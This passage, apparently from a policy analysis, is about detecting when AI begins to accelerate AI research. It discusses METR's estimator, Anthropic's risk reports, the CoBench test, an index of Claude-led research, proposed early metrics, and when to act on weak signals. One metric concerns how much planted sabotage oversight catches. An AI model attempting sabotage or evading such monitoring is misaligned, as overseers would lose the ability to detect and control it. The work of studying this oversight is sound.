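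Bova recommends wider use of METR's logistic estimator, which reduces the lag. It fits an S-shaped curve to a model's successes and failures on tasks of many lengths, then finds the length at which the model would succeed half the time. If the odds of success halve whenever the task length doubles, a model that succeeds half the time on two-hour tasks will succeed on 20% of eight-hour tasks. An evaluator who runs only eight-hour tasks and waits for the model to succeed on half of them will get no warning yet. An evaluator who fits the curve can see that the length at which the model succeeds half the time must double twice to reach eight hours. If that length keeps doubling every four months, this gives eight months' warning.

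### What Anthropic could see in September

Anthropic's system card of 1 September shows how quickly a verdict can go out of date. Anthropic still read the jump at Mythos Preview as a one-time shift, and dropped that reading ten weeks later. Since METR found in October that the pace had roughly doubled, much of the change had probably already happened when the September card came out. (The card's main claim was that AI had not caused a sustained doubling, and this may still have been right.)

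The newest score was too uncertain to settle the question. The 95% interval for Mythos 5.1 on Anthropic's index ran from 158.2 to 169.0, a range equal to more than nine months of progress at the old rate.

Anthropic warned that its indicators lag and said its confidence had fallen, partly because it was seeing "early signs of potential acceleration". But it redacted many of its leading indicators from the public Risk Report because they are sensitive, so outsiders couldn't judge how strong those signs were.

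### METR's review of the February report

In its February Risk Report, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* agrees with the conclusion but finds the evidence inadequate to establish it.

The main evidence was a survey of 16 staff. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer was "unlikely", which meant a chance below 50%, so the result would have been the same whether all 16 put the chance at 1% or at 45%.

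Five people at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, and afterwards fifteen of the sixteen people surveyed chose the lowest option. The other never answered the question directly, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted that person as a no. METR also thought the survey's wording might have influenced people, since it asked about capabilities "we don't expect to see". The argument also dealt only with full automation, but AI could greatly speed up research while people still chose the direction of the research.

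METR was persuaded largely by evidence that arrived after Anthropic released Opus 4.6. It had its own test results, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. By the time METR sent Anthropic its finished review, on 27 April, the company had published its system card for Mythos Preview, which the review doesn't cover.

METR asked for a larger survey with neutral wording and an option for chances below 1%. It also asked for measures that would change sooner, such as algorithmic efficiency and spending on different research inputs.

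### CoBench

Anthropic has since built an internal test, CoBench, from its own past problems. A model gets a snapshot of the company's code, logs, internal messages and documents from an earlier date, and has to find the root cause of a problem engineers later solved. Another model grades the answer against the cause the engineers found.

Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score at least 85% on CoBench, and possibly much higher. A score below 85% can therefore be used to rule out full replacement. In the August Risk Report, according to thezvi, Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and an unreleased model called Model 2 scored 62.8%. These scores cover only the harder problems, because Anthropic had left out those that Mythos Preview solves reliably.

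Model 2 beat Mythos 5 by 12.5 percentage points on CoBench but by only 1.5 points on Anthropic's general index, a gap thezvi equates to about a month of progress. He suspects Anthropic didn't bother to give Model 2 a broad set of general skills. If a company builds models specially for research, a general index could miss much of their progress, and CoBench would detect it before those models had time to affect the next release.

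The ranking isn't very reliable, though. Mythos 5 scored below its predecessor. In September, Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Claude Opus 5, although Anthropic's impression was that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more useful for this kind of work. CoBench also tests only diagnosis, on problems with known answers, and doesn't cover deciding what to research. And a model could double the pace of progress while scoring far below 85%, because it can speed up people's work without replacing them.

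### How much of the research Claude leads

Later in September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale, which Epoch AI developed. It runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. Anthropic used Slack messages and other internal records to estimate that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. No area had reached AL5.

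This measure moved months before Anthropic revised its view of the slope. It is also closer to research than a count of code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the company's eightfold rise in lines of code "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

But the underlying change may have been less sudden than the rise from 1% to 26% suggests, because steady progress can produce a sharp jump in the share of tasks above a line. Suppose AI's involvement varies across tasks along a bell curve, and the whole curve moves up at a steady rate. If the share above the AL4 line rises from 1% to 26% in one half-year, it would have risen from almost nothing to 1% in the half-year before, and would reach 85% in the half-year after.

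We also can't infer from the index how much faster research is going. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and gave no help with the rest, research would go 1 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. But people spend time supervising the tasks Claude leads, and Claude helps with other tasks too. It may also lead some tasks that nobody would have done without it.

Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges two weaknesses in its index. Companies have no standard method for this kind of index, and using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. If Anthropic changes the rating model, the index could change even if the work stays the same.

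### Other early measures

Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics, several of which companies could start collecting quickly. The table gives eight of them.

| Metric | What it could show early | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Trials of AI alone, people alone and mixed teams | People no longer adding much | Long projects with unclear goals |
| Share of planted sabotage that oversight catches | Weak oversight, before a real incident | Whether models would attempt sabotage unprompted |
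| Yearly fall in the computing power needed for the same performance | Faster improvement in methods | Whether AI or people found the improvements |
| Software that logs how researchers spend their time | A move from writing code to checking it | Whether the work is any good |
| Defects in AI output, by amount of human review | Reviewers falling behind | Defects that nobody finds |
| Share of computing power that runs models internally | Agents taking on more research | What the agents achieve |
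| Computing costs as a share of research spending | Machines replacing staff | Dearer chips and bigger training runs, which look the same |
| List of actions AI may take without approval | Growing reliance on AI | Actions that break the rules |

Chan and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together. For example, they would worry more about a rise in AI's use for high-stakes decisions if defects in AI output were also rising. They also want companies to track whether AI is automating safety research as fast as it is automating research that makes models more capable. Anthropic has published a little on this. In one week of July, safety work received about 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research, and about 12% of the subset used for AI-driven research. Anthropic warns that computing power is an imperfect measure of safety work, some of which depends more on people.

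Watching many metrics makes false alarms more likely. If each of the fourteen metrics has a 10% chance of a false alarm in a given quarter, and the false alarms are independent, there will be at least one in 77% of quarters. Requiring four alarms at once lowers this to about 4%, but then a real change that moves only three metrics goes unreported. In practice the false alarms won't be independent, since a large purchase of computers could set off several at once.

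### Fixing the threshold in advance

A company that chooses its threshold after seeing the data can always find a reason to dismiss the data. thezvi makes this complaint about AI companies in general. If a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, he expects the company to change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. He accepts that companies must sometimes relax their rules, because otherwise nobody would dare to write strict ones, but he wants a much higher bar for changing them while a decision is pending.

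A numerical threshold alone isn't enough to prevent this. Anthropic's November estimate of the slope ratio was below 2, but its interval extended above 2. "A doubling" could reasonably mean that the best estimate reaches 2 or that the interval includes 2, and only the second condition was met in November. Anthropic's rule also requires AI to be the likely cause, so it needs to specify who decides that and how sure they must be.

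Fixing the details in advance has a drawback, because measures can stop being useful, as Anthropic's old research tasks did. A company can partly deal with this by naming a replacement measure beforehand, or by agreeing to treat the threshold as crossed if the measure stops working and it has no other way to rule out the danger.

### Who gets to see the numbers

The earliest indicators are often the ones companies least want to publish, since they could show rivals what is working. CSET says that information about automated research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Participants in its workshop broadly agreed that extreme acceleration was possible but disagreed about how likely it was. CSET warns that such acceleration could happen secretly inside a company, with few visible effects until the resulting systems began operating outside it.

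One compromise is to let an outside group see the evidence in confidence. METR reviewed the February report under a nondisclosure agreement that let Anthropic remove sensitive passages, and METR could tell readers if it did. Anthropic removed nothing, but it also had the right to veto the whole review, which METR wants to end in future. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. Such a statement puts little burden on a company and lets readers know whether the redactions matter.

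Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. Totals protect secrets but could hide the case CSET describes. If five companies of equal size report their pace of progress and one doubles its pace, the average rises by only 20%. The government would therefore need to see each company's figures, even if the public saw only the totals.

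### Acting on a weak signal

Whether to act depends on what the response costs as well as on how likely the danger is. A false alarm costs whatever the company spent on the response. A missed detection costs the harm that the response would have prevented. Acting is worthwhile if:

probability that the danger is real > cost of the response ÷ harm it would prevent

The costs below are invented, in arbitrary units.

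| Response | Cost | Harm prevented if the danger is real | Worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure monthly instead of quarterly | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| Restrict what internal agents can do | 9 | 60 | 15% |
| Pause training | 40 | 100 | 40% |

In the earlier Bayesian example, a bend in the trend raised the probability from 10% to 20% that AI had doubled the pace. This weak evidence is enough to justify restricting the agents, which wasn't worthwhile at 10%, but not enough to justify a pause. If trends rarely bent without AI, the same bend would raise the probability to 50%, and a pause would be worthwhile too.

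One argument against acting early is that false alarms are common, as Ho and colleagues found in their simulations. A company that paused at every alarm would often pause unnecessarily while its rivals carried on, and its staff would learn to distrust the alarm. Tying a disruptive response to an early measure also gives people a reason to keep that measure low, which is Goodhart's problem again.

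But waiting for better evidence is also risky. It could take about nine months to tell a doubled slope from a single jump, and in that time a quantity that doubles every four months would grow by a factor of 4.8. If an alarm turns out to be false, the company can undo most cheap responses, but it may not be able to undo the harm from missing a real one. This favours starting cheap, reversible measures on weak evidence and keeping expensive ones for stronger evidence, although a company that judges the costs itself may be tempted to call every serious response expensive.

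The longest preparations need to start earliest. Anthropic's policy lists several that it plans to finish by the time its models reach the threshold for automated research, including ambitious security projects and central logs of all critical AI development. thezvi thinks the company isn't close to completing the list. If the work takes a year and the indicator lags by six months, Anthropic has to begin eighteen months before the indicator shows that a model has crossed the threshold.
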